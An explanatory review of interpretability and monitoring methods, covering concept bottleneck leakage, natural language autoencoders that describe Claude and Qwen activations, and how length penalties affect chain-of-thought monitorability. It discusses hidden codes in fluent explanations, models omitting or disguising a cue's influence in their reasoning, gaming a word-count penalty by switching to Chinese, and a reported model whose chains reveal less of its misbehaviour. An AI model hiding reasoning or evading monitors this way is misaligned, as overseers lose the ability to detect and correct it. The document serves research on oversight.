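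Some of what a soft score adds is ordinary uncertainty. A score of 0.83 is honest if 83 per cent of the birds that receive it have red wings, and if the label predictor uses it only as that probability:

P(species) = 0.83 × P(species if red) + 0.17 × P(species if not red)

Changing the score to 0.81 then moves the probability of any species by at most 2 percentage points. If the same change turns a confident "cat" into a confident "dog", the label predictor is using information encoded in the score beyond the concept's probability. Even an accurate probability can carry extra information, because a score may be low when reeds hide the wing, and reeds suggest certain species.

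*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) separated uncertainty about the concepts from extra information encoded in their scores. It ran the concept predictor many times with random parts switched off, rounded each result and averaged the label predictions. Accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, as it should, on data whose concepts contained no information about the label, and rose again on tasks where uncertainty about the concepts mattered.

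*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues more broadly that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. On this view, leakage is benign if it supplies information the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of each score that a person corrects. To encourage this, the paper adds a loss that penalizes the model for predicting the wrong label after the true concepts have replaced the predicted ones.

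The main test was on bird images labelled with only 22 concepts. A leaking model with 500 additional unlabelled values reached 73.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 47.6 for an independently trained model without them, and corrections raised the leaking model's accuracy further. For each species, the two label predictors shared an average of 4.3 of their five largest weights, almost as many as two independently trained models shared (4.5). Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaking model uses concepts in much the same way as the independent one. That comparison leaves out the combined effect of hundreds of smaller weights, which must account for much of the 26-point gain. The hard model's predictions are less accurate but fully explained by its concepts, whereas the leaking model's 22 scores don't show which of its answers depended on something else.

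Correcting a concept score can reveal whether it contains extra information, because the correction replaces the decimal that would hold it. If a wing is red and a person changes its score from 0.81 to 1, the model should usually become more accurate. But if the model had used the decimal to encode the species, the correction erases that information. In Havasi and colleagues' experiments, soft models with sequential or joint training got worse as people supplied more true concept values, while hard models and independently trained soft ones improved.

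*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applied the same test to several newer designs. Revealing all the true concepts sharply lowered the accuracy of a "label-free" model, whose concepts come from other AI models instead of human annotators. That model had also stayed almost as accurate when the researchers shuffled its concept labels, which should have reduced it to guessing. The shuffling result matters because a label predictor that has never received an exact 0 or 1 may fail after a correction for that reason alone. Passing the correction test is weaker evidence, since Espinosa Zarlenga's model passes it while still using 500 unlabelled values.

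## Natural language autoencoders: rebuilding activations from text

A concept bottleneck model's explanations can use only the concepts its developers listed in advance. People who audit language models often cannot write such a list, because they are looking for problems nobody has thought of yet. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no list. One model describes a second model's internal state in ordinary English, and a third model rebuilds that state from the description alone.

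Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models and used one to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before any obvious cue in the prompt. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language.

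Training rewards the description for helping the third model, but its intended reader is the auditor.

### Verbalizer and reconstructor

As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. This list, called an activation, encodes what the model has computed so far. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works with the activations of a single layer, which in the Claude models is about two-thirds of the way through.

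The verbalizer is a copy of the model under study. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder, and the system inserts the activation h where the placeholder's own vector would normally go. The verbalizer then writes an explanation z, usually four or five short snippets of text. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads z and produces an estimate of the activation, AR(z). Training lowers the average squared error:

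loss = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that returned h̄ for every explanation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. In CycleGAN, corrections passed back from one generator into the other, but here they cannot pass back through the verbalizer's choice of words. The verbalizer therefore learns by reinforcement learning, as CycleCap's captioning model did, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. Both models change at every step, so the reconstructor is still a co-trained decoder. The researchers point out that nothing in the loss requires the explanation to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

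### The warm start and the KL penalty

Two additions to the training keep the explanations in English. The first is a supervised warm start. Training from plain copies of the model was unstable, partly because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. So the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to list the features a language model is most likely using to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from the lists.

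The warm start gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with each doubling of training steps adding roughly the same amount. The explanations kept the style of Claude's lists throughout. They may also have kept Claude's mistakes, because Claude read only the text and had to guess how a model would process it.

The other addition is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. As Šekrst and Geld explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the penalty compares the verbalizer's probabilities for each next token with those it had just after the warm start. The verbalizer can move away from its original way of writing only if doing so improves reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

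Šekrst and Geld write that penalizing divergence from the warm-started verbalizer prevents explanations that the reconstructor can exploit but a person cannot understand. The penalty does strongly discourage gibberish, because the warm-started verbalizer would almost never have written it. It is much less effective against a code made of fluent sentences. Suppose the warm-started verbalizer would choose with equal probability among 1,024 sensible explanations of some activation. If training teaches it always to write a particular one of them, the divergence is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Like other penalties on information, this one is as large for a correct detail as for an entry in a private code.

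Explanations are also limited to fewer than 500 tokens. The activations come from longer texts, so the verbalizer cannot copy out everything the model has read, though it does sometimes quote whole sentences.

### A budget for one activation

An estimate in bits suggests how much information the objective requires 500 tokens of English to carry. Each activation in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with a publicly released NLA, contains 3,584 numbers (Denamganaï, 2026, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*). If these numbers were independent and Gaussian with equal variance, each would need ½ log₂(1/(1 − FVE)) bits by the rate-distortion formula. For an FVE of 0.7, that is 0.87 bits per number, or about 3,100 bits in total.

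A common estimate is that English prose carries about one bit per character, because much of each word is predictable from the preceding text. At four characters per token, 500 tokens hold about 2,000 bits. The honest capacity is lower, since some of those bits encode choices of wording that don't affect the meaning.

| FVE | Bits needed under the Gaussian assumption | Excess over 2,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
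| 0.35 | 1,100 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2,400 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 3,100 | 1,100 |
| 0.8 | 4,200 | 2,200 |

On these figures, the warm start requires no more information than honest English can carry, and reinforcement learning exceeds that limit at an FVE of about 0.54. Text that didn't have to be honest English would have enough room for the extra information. Qwen's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so 500 tokens in any order could hold up to 8,600 bits.

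However, the middle column is an upper bound, and probably a very loose one. Real activations vary mostly in a few directions, and leaving out the rest adds little error. Suppose 100 directions share 90 per cent of the variance equally. To reach an FVE of 0.7, the reconstructor can leave out all the other directions and still have an error in these 100 equal to 20 per cent of the total variance. That takes ½ log₂(0.9/0.2) = 1.08 bits per direction, or about 110 bits in total, which fits in a couple of sentences.

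A measurement on a similar model supports the lower figure. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the source text and no explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64. Twelve tokens from the model's vocabulary hold at most 206 bits, so an FVE of 0.64 requires no more than that on their data. The formula for 3,584 independent Gaussian numbers would have given about 2,600 bits.

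The budget therefore identifies a risk but does not prove that the objective requires more than English can carry. The 12-token result also points to a different problem. Quoting the end of the text is an honest and easy way to help the reconstructor, but the auditor already has the text. When Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbalizer the activations from 12 consecutive positions, its explanations repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA. They warn that such quotations could convey much of the activation to the reconstructor without describing it in a way a reader could use, although they saw no sign in their auditing scores that this was yet a serious problem.

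### Garbled runs and rewrite tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that some early NLA runs without the warm start degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. This is the clearest evidence that an NLA can reconstruct activations from unreadable text. Anyone reading the garbled output could see that something had gone wrong, but a code inside fluent English would be harder to notice. The researchers think that enough training would probably produce hidden codes eventually.

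To check their finished systems for such a code, they rewrote the explanations and measured the FVE again. Paraphrasing an explanation, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow as training went on. A code that depended on particular English words would be unlikely to survive translation. These results are good evidence that the reconstructor relies mostly on the explanations' ordinary meaning.

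Two other rewrites lowered the FVE much more, and the drop may have grown late in training. One condensed the explanation into two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other. The researchers do not count this as clear evidence of a code, because both rewrites also remove ordinary content. For example, a summary with room for 100 bits would lower the FVE whether the original explanation held 300 bits of plain detail or 200 bits of plain detail and 100 bits of code. Likewise, a larger drop late in training could mean that later explanations contain more plain detail or more code.

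The coherence result still matters because two contradictory claims about a text may together indicate its general subject, even though they cannot both be true. If they help the reconstructor, it is using information that a reader who takes each claim literally would miss.

Deliberately changing an explanation's meaning gives a further check. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit words with mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". The intervention worked as intended about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". The reconstructor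 therefore responded to the edited words roughly as an English reader would.

Denamganaï ran separate rewrite tests on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using 60 conversations. Each rewrite's damage score is 0 if it leaves the reconstructed activation unchanged, and 1 if it moves the reconstruction as far as an explanation of a different activation would. Paraphrases by a model that had not trained with the NLA had a median damage of 0.021. Shuffling the words of an explanation caused damage of 0.152.

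Ordinary meaning depends on word order ("the user corrects the model" and "the model corrects the user" contain the same words), so Denamganaï is too quick to infer that any private convention lies mainly there. Two smaller findings are harder to dismiss. At the same amount of changed wording, outside paraphrases did 0.073 more damage than substitutions taken from the verbalizer's own most likely words, a difference that was barely statistically significant. About 5 per cent of the paraphrases also caused damage above 0.25 even though a judging model had accepted them as faithful, and readers cannot identify these paraphrases from the text alone.

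### Poor writing and false claims

Writing quality in the Claude NLAs also fell steadily during training, which was visible without any test for codes. This is unsurprising because the objective does not reward good writing. Part of the decline may come from an incidental choice, the logarithm that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied to the reward. In informal tests without it, writing quality and coherence were substantially better at the same FVE, though training was slower.

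The explanations also made many false claims about the text the model had read, and how often they did so stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage on Korean history, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise auditors to look for recurring themes and to confirm anything important by another method.

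They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Removing a true claim raised it more than removing a false one, and among false claims, removing one on a related subject raised it more than removing one on an unrelated subject. Both trends were noisy. If a false claim names a chronicle that the passage never mentions, the reconstructor can still use the name to infer that the subject is Korean history. An auditor who reads only for themes can infer the same thing without being misled into thinking that the passage mentions the chronicle.

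Šekrst and Geld argue that this is to be expected when a score rewards identifying an activation without checking whether the description is true. They imagine an explanation in which a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and represents a decision to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to locate the activation, so the claim about the decision could be false without lowering the score, provided its wording points to the same region. The deletion test covered only claims about the source text, so it does not settle whether training favours true claims about the model's own reasoning, which are the claims auditors need most.

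Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes a similar argument and tests it by reversing individual claims in the explanations of a released NLA. According to Denamganaï's summary, reversing a main claim lowered the reconstruction score by at least 0.05 in only about 2 per cent of cases. One claim among many is unlikely to change the score much, so the percentage depends heavily on that threshold. Even so, a good score for a whole explanation gives little assurance about any single claim in it.

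### Why no reconstruction score can certify readability

Denamganaï turns this concern into a short proof. Take any trained NLA and a rule σ that exchanges texts one for one. For example, σ might replace "rewarded" with "penalized" and "penalized" with "rewarded" wherever they occur. Now build a new NLA whose verbalizer applies σ to everything it writes, and whose reconstructor undoes σ before reading. Writing AV for the verbalizer and ∘ for doing one step after another,

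(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

The two rules cancel out, so the new NLA rebuilds every activation exactly as the old one did. Its FVE and any other score that depends only on the input and output activations are unchanged. But an auditor who now reads that the model expects a penalty would have read the opposite in the old explanation. So no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a person will read the explanations correctly.

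The proof shows that such NLAs can exist, not that training produces them, and Denamganaï accepts that reconstruction and readability may go together in the NLAs that people train. The warm start begins training in plain English, and the KL penalty discourages exchanging two words wherever the warm-started verbalizer strongly favored one of them. These safeguards, rather than the reconstruction error, tie the words to their ordinary meanings.

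The outcome also depends on what the warm start teaches. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately used implausible explanations to warm-start an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. After reinforcement learning, it reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as a normally trained NLA's 0.70. But a judging model rated 0.7 per cent of its claims as plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the normal one.

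### The right conversation but the wrong details

If reconstruction scores cannot measure readability, a separate test is needed. Denamganaï tested whether a monitor could use the explanations to tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones. The tests used the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B (96 conversations) and Gemma-3-12B (93 conversations). A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation. For each account, it then wrote up to eight false versions with one claim altered and up to eight with two claims altered. For example, one false version changed a "reality-shifting adventure" to a "time-traveling" one. In an easier test, the wrong options were true accounts of other conversations.

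Altered accounts can sound slightly unnatural, so a monitor might pick the true one without any evidence. To allow for this, Denamganaï ran each monitor again with evidence from the wrong conversation and used that score as a baseline:

gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The table gives the gains for Qwen2.5-7B. A gain of 100 per cent means the right evidence raised the monitor's score from its baseline to perfect. In the last column, a paraphrase replaces the true account, so a monitor cannot succeed by recognizing its wording.

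| Monitor and its evidence | Finding the right conversation (%) | Rejecting altered accounts (%) | Rejecting them, true account paraphrased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, transcript | 94.7 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
| Language model, explanation | 73.3 | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| NLA's reconstructor, explanation | 58.4 | 17.8 | 2.0 |
| Linear probe, activation | 73.6 | 17.3 | 4.9 |

The explanations were usually good enough to identify which conversation they came from, but not to detect a false detail about it. The language model did better at rejecting altered accounts with Gemma's explanations, but the gain of about 26 per cent was still far below what it achieved with the transcript. Results with transcripts were near-perfect partly because a model reading the same transcript had already filtered the altered accounts.

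Denamganaï attributes the gap to the loss, which compares each reconstruction with a single target and never requires an explanation to rule out a similar but false account. Other results in the study make this less certain. The linear probe, a simple predictor that works directly from the activation, was no better at rejecting false details, so the information needed to reject some of them may be missing from the activation or hard to extract. Methods without a reconstruction objective did not do better. An Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, gave a gain of 19 per cent on Gemma, though Denamganaï gave it a generic request outside its usual purpose. The logit lens, which lists the words an activation makes most likely, gave at most 7 per cent.

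In another test, the activations did contain the missing information. Each model answered multiple-choice questions accompanied by a hint, such as a professor's opinion. Denamganaï compared the model's answers with and without the hint to find where the hint had changed the answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a linear probe on the activations scored 0.73 and 0.72 at detecting these cases for Qwen on two sets of questions, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. Yet none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint.

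One short sentence would have been enough to mention the hint's influence, so lack of room cannot explain the omission. A more likely reason is that mentioning a fact reduces squared error only to the extent that the fact moves the activation, regardless of its importance to an auditor. If the hint's influence accounts for 0.1 per cent of the variance, mentioning it can raise the FVE by at most 0.001.

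Denamganaï also used the altered accounts to look for private codes, by swapping the two NLAs' reconstructors. If an NLA uses a private code, its own reconstructor should get more from its explanations than the other NLA's reconstructor does. On Qwen's explanations, the two reconstructors performed within 0.3 percentage points of each other. On Gemma's, Gemma's own reconstructor had an advantage of 12.2 points, which Denamganaï interprets as a private convention. The advantage reversed when a paraphrase replaced the true account, and the paper does not explain why.

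The comparison has another weakness, because Gemma's reconstructor might be better at reconstructing activations in general. It matched Qwen's reconstructor on Qwen's explanations and beat it on Gemma's. The same two results would appear if Gemma's reconstructor were about 6 points better overall and co-training added about 6 points in both NLAs. Monitors failed to reject most false details with both NLAs, so a private code in one of them cannot be the main cause.

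### Longer training and a short factuality phase

Bazzani and Mossing tracked how useful the explanations were during training. They trained twelve NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds each, using four versions of the method. Explanations could be up to 150 tokens long, and the KL penalty had a weight of 0.01. Every measure of usefulness improved sharply in the first 100 rounds, but the measures diverged after that.

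Two of the scores declined while reconstruction kept improving. One measured whether the explanation named a plausible method for a mathematics problem that the model had answered without written working. The other measured how well the explanations revealed the period in which a book passage was written. Scores for guessing a blogger's age and for detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stayed roughly level. For most of training, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing a secret word that a model was concealing and at describing concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations.

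Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some scores fell because training replaced useful information with details that helped reconstruction more. This is plausible given the length limit, since 150 tokens of English hold only about 600 bits and a new detail may have to displace an old one. The scores that stayed level may have done so because the activations contain little of the relevant information.

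Despite the declines, the explanations contained information that an outside reader could use. Qwen3-8B identified a writer's age group, period or native language better from the explanations than from the writer's own text, for almost all of 32 ways of asking. It had not been trained to read these explanations, though the verbalizer began as a copy of it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for twelve models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The explanations from these models' NLAs included the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. The verbalizer could not have copied the word from anything the models wrote, though it may have worked it out from the hints.

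To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase of 50 rounds in which a judging model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each explanation's accuracy from 1 to 9. The reward became

reward = reconstruction reward + β(s − 5)/4

where s is the judge's score. They set β so that accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. The share of correct claims rose substantially, and the only clear cost was a lower sensitivity to injected concepts.

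Rewarding accuracy throughout training worked less well, because the explanations became vague. For an announcement by a university's Korean language programme, the standard NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. An NLA trained with accuracy rewards from the start described an "academic event or presentation announcement", probably at a university, which was correct but much less specific. After the short phase, the judge's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

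The judge checked claims against the source text and several sampled continuations. Claims about the model's inner state that the judge could not check this way did not affect the score, so the factuality phase did not directly train the verbalizer to make them more accurate.

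## Chain of thought under length penalties

Many language models write out part of their own working. Before answering a hard question, a reasoning model produces a chain of thought, a running text of intermediate results, plans and corrections. Developers often have a second language model, the monitor, read this text for signs of cheating or other unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that this can be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and final answers. (The chain is the working text itself, not the summary of it that some products show to users.)

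Long chains are slow and expensive to generate, so developers often reward models for keeping them short. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three ways of doing this:

- ThinkPrune cuts every response off at a fixed number of tokens and gives a reward if the remaining text contains the right answer. Responses that already fit get no further pressure.
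- L1 puts a target length in the prompt. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus α × |target − length|, where α sets the strength of the penalty.
- A group length penalty (GLP) compares several responses to the same problem. Correct responses earn a bonus for being shorter than the others and lose some reward for being longer. Wrong ones never earn a bonus for being short.

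None of these rewards depends on whether anyone, including the monitor meant to read it, can follow the chain. The accuracy part rewards whatever working helps the model reach the right answer, and the length part limits the room for that working. The model is both encoder and decoder, because it writes intermediate results and then uses them to generate later tokens.

### Twenty running totals

Suppose a model has to add 20 random digits and report the last digit of the sum. After each addition it keeps only the last digit of the running total, so 7 + 5 gives 2. Each running total has ten equally likely values and holds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Writing down all 20 totals takes about 66 bits.

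A plain sentence such as "After the fourth number, the total is 2" takes about eight tokens, so a 40-token limit leaves room for five totals, which carry 17 bits. If the model needs to write down every total to get the sum right, it needs about 50 bits more than this style can honestly carry. But with a vocabulary of 100,000, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so 40 tokens could carry 664 bits, ten times what the totals require.

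The 66-bit figure applies to a reader who cannot redo the sum, such as a model that can manage only one addition at a time. The 20 digits in the prompt determine every total, so in Shannon's sense the chain adds no information to the prompt.

### Shorthand, omission, drift and codes

The simplest way to meet the limit is to write more compactly. A bare list of 20 digits fits into 40 tokens even if every space uses a token, and a person can still read it. As with the map legend for roof colours, a better convention raises the honest capacity and removes the excess.

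*Shorthand for Thought* (2026) applies this idea by merging phrases that recur in reasoning into single "supertokens" and training a model to use them. The merged phrases mostly organize the text and are predictable, so they carry little information for the many tokens they take up. Each supertoken stands for a fixed phrase, so software can replace it with the full phrase for a reader. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) goes further and trains a model to reason in a new, reserved vocabulary. Nobody could mistake that vocabulary for English, so it doesn't mislead the monitor, but the monitor cannot read it either.

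A second possibility is that the model writes less of its work down. If it learns to add four digits at a time internally, it needs to write only every fourth total. The required information then fits in five true sentences, but a monitor sees only a quarter of the totals it would need to check every addition.

More capable models may be able to leave more out of their chains of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, as reporting that the model's chains contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The quoted passage does not attribute the decline to length penalties.

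Words can also change their meaning. A model might first write "reset" when the total returns to zero, and later use it whenever the total passes ten. The model still adds correctly, but a reader who assumes the word has its usual meaning will misread the chain. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy of ways a chain can fail to show a model's reasoning, calls this linguistic drift, a category that also includes clipped, ungrammatical sentences and mixtures of languages.

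To use a hidden code, the model would still write the five ordinary sentences but encode the other 15 totals in their wording. That requires 10 bits per sentence, or about 1,000 interchangeable ways of stating each total. The model would also have to calculate with the encoded totals, and *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* found that it is much harder for models to learn to conceal computation than to conceal messages.

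If none of these solutions works, accuracy falls. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that too much pressure to shorten responses can disrupt the intermediate steps and make a model repeat itself. Its responses may then get longer even as its accuracy collapses.

### Predicting a model from a shorter chain

Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied the three kinds of length pressure to Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They then tested two uses of the chain of thought on other tasks.

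The first test resembled Hase and Potts's training reward. It gave another language model, the predictor, the original question and the model's answer, then measured how much adding the chain helped the predictor guess the model's answer to a related question. For instance, the two questions might describe patients who differ only in their genetic risk of diabetes. The score was a gain like Denamganaï's, with the predictor's accuracy without the chain as the baseline, so 100 per cent would mean that the predictor guessed every answer correctly with the chain.

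The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training method. It did not simply follow the amount of compression, as three of the results illustrate.

| Model and method | Reduction in chain length (%) | Gain before training (%) | Gain after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | about 70 | 38.4 | about 21 |
| Qwen3-4B, GLP | 75 | 32.7 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GLP | 65 | 29.8 | 33.1 |

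Most of the losses came from less consistent answers. If a model answers "yes" to a question 60 per cent of the time, a predictor can be right at most 60 per cent of the time, whatever explanation it is given. Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimated this ceiling by drawing ten answers to each question. Across the 15 settings, the change in gain correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in chain length (0.46).

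On the diabetes data, the original Olmo model answered "yes" for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and "no" for 99 per cent of the others. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered "yes" 91 per cent of the time for patients in the diabetic range, about half the time for prediabetic patients and a quarter of the time for those with normal glucose. The gain from its chains dropped from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent. In its chains, the model still presented raised glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably.

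Some information did disappear from the chains. When the related question led the model to a different answer, the original chains lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. After training, the chains lowered it by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

### Detecting a biasing cue

The second test was whether a monitor could tell from the chain of thought that a cue in the prompt had changed the model's answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a measure from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it clears, so a monitor that gets 90 per cent of each right scores 0.81. The version used in this test also allows for answers that would have matched the cue anyway.

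In some prompts, the cue was information about the user's views. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original on these prompts, even with chains up to 70 per cent shorter. The shortest chains still began by summarizing the user's profile and relating the answer to it.

Other prompts were medical questions with an added sentence favouring a wrong answer, such as a claim that most colleagues believed it. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less on these. With L1 at a target of 512 tokens, all three models lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

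Mentioning a colleague's opinion takes one short sentence, so 512 tokens leave ample room for it. The loss was more closely related to how much training had shortened a model's chains, relative to their original length, than to their absolute length. Olmo with the 512-token target wrote longer chains than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

Guan and colleagues found that monitorability tends to rise with the length of the chain. The L1 results are consistent with this, because the same trained Qwen3-4B model lost little monitorability with a target of 3,000 tokens and more with targets of 1,000 and 512. This comparison holds the training fixed. The others are with the original models, so some of those differences may come from further training on mathematics rather than from the length pressure.

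A plausible explanation is that the model learns a general habit of leaving out whatever does not advance the solution. The mathematics problems contained no colleagues' opinions, so training neither rewarded nor penalized mentioning them. If the habit carries over to medical questions, the model may omit a colleague's opinion even when there is room to mention it. The omission would then be a side effect of the length pressure, and could occur without the medical task requiring more information than the output can carry.

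### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Whether compression appears to make chains of thought more or less honest depends partly on what counts as disclosing a hint. One test requires only that the chain mention the hint, while a stricter one requires that it present the hint as a reason for the answer. A model that writes "the professor suggests A, but I should work this out myself" and then chooses A because of the hint passes only the first test.

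The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose that, of the chains of thought for 100 answers changed by a hint, 60 mention the hint before training, but 40 of those dismiss it and 20 disclose that the answer relied on it. After training, 45 mention the hint and 40 disclose the reliance. Mentions have fallen by a quarter, while disclosures have doubled. In this example the length penalty has mostly removed the dismissals, which used tokens and misinformed the reader.

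Both kinds of failure occurred on the medical questions. With the 512-token target, Qwen3-8B usually failed by leaving the cue out. The monitor classified its chain of thought as ignoring the cue in 40 per cent of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6 per cent before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreement with a clinical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". Such cases rose from 11 to 37 per cent. A test that checks whether the chain mentions the cue would count these chains as honest, even though they give the monitor no reason to suspect that the cue influenced the answer.

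The effect also depends on the type of penalty and the task. MacDermott and colleagues (2025), cited by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, found that penalizing the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability. Some of their models learned to lower the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, perhaps because Chinese has no spaces between words, so the counter found fewer of them. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), by contrast, predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this in toy tasks with a penalty on chains above a fixed length.

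### How much the chain reveals about the output

These tests each look for a particular influence. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, asked what a chain must contain to help any monitor at all. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain and O the final output. The information that the chain adds about the output, for someone who already has the prompt, is

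I(Z;O|X) = H(O|X) − H(O|X,Z)

Let Y be the property the monitor looks for, such as whether a program passes its tests by cheating. Since Y depends only on the prompt and the output, the information splits into two parts:

I(Z;O|X) = I(Z;Y|X) + I(Z;O|X,Y)

If the total is zero, both parts are zero, and the chain cannot improve any monitor's accuracy. A positive total is necessary for improvement but not sufficient. For example, a chain might reveal only whether a program will use a loop or recursion. That can be a full bit of information about the output, but it doesn't help detect cheating if cheating is equally common in both kinds of program.

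For an ideal monitor, the gain in accuracy from reading the chain is at most

√(2 × I(Z;Y|X))

If the chain adds 0.02 bits of information about cheating, it can raise a monitor's accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. Actual monitors may gain much less because of elicitation error and what Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. The information gap is how much worse the monitor is than the model at predicting the output from the chain. A hidden code creates such a gap, but using the model as its own monitor removes it, because the model then interprets the chain exactly as it does when answering. Elicitation error is how badly the monitor would judge cheating even if it had the output, and can arise when the chain contains a persuasive excuse. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which have limited ability to reason in hidden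 codes.

The measure I(Z;O|X) can never exceed H(O|X), the variation in the model's outputs to a single prompt, so it misses some of what a reader might want from a chain. If a model always adds the 20 digits correctly and words its answer the same way, I(Z;O|X) is zero, even if the chain clearly lists every total and saves a reader the work of adding them. The measure is more useful when the same prompt can lead to different behaviour, such as an honest program on one attempt and a cheating one on the next.

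### Restoring what compression removed

A follow-up by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used this quantity to repair a compressed model. The researchers first shortened the chains of gpt-oss-120b by training it on difficult science questions. For each question the model wrote eight responses, and the reward for a response was

reward = correct − g × (length − median) / (longest − median)

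Responses of median length or shorter received no penalty. The switch g was 1 if all eight answers were correct and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applied only to questions the model could answer reliably.

Another language model then scored each chain from 0 to 4 for legibility (how easily a person could follow it) and for coverage (how much of the reasoning behind the answer it contained). The monitorability score is the square root of the product of these two scores. The table shows the effect of 200 training steps on three question sets: GPQA-Diamond (science), MMLU-Pro (many subjects) and AIME (competition mathematics).

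| Test | Monitorability before | Monitorability after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 78.6 | 75.5 |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 77.9 | 58.8 |

The same training cut the median chain from 681 tokens to 230 in a separate test on GPQA questions, where the model was also told how to write its chain. The large fall in accuracy on AIME suggests that the model had dropped working it needed there, and had neither found a compact enough way to write it nor learned to do it internally.

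To repair the chains, Anwar and colleagues drew n chains and outputs for each prompt and rewarded chain zᵢ according to how much more probable it made its own output oᵢ than the whole group of chains did on average:

reward = (1/length of oᵢ) × [log π(oᵢ|x,zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ|x,zₖ))]

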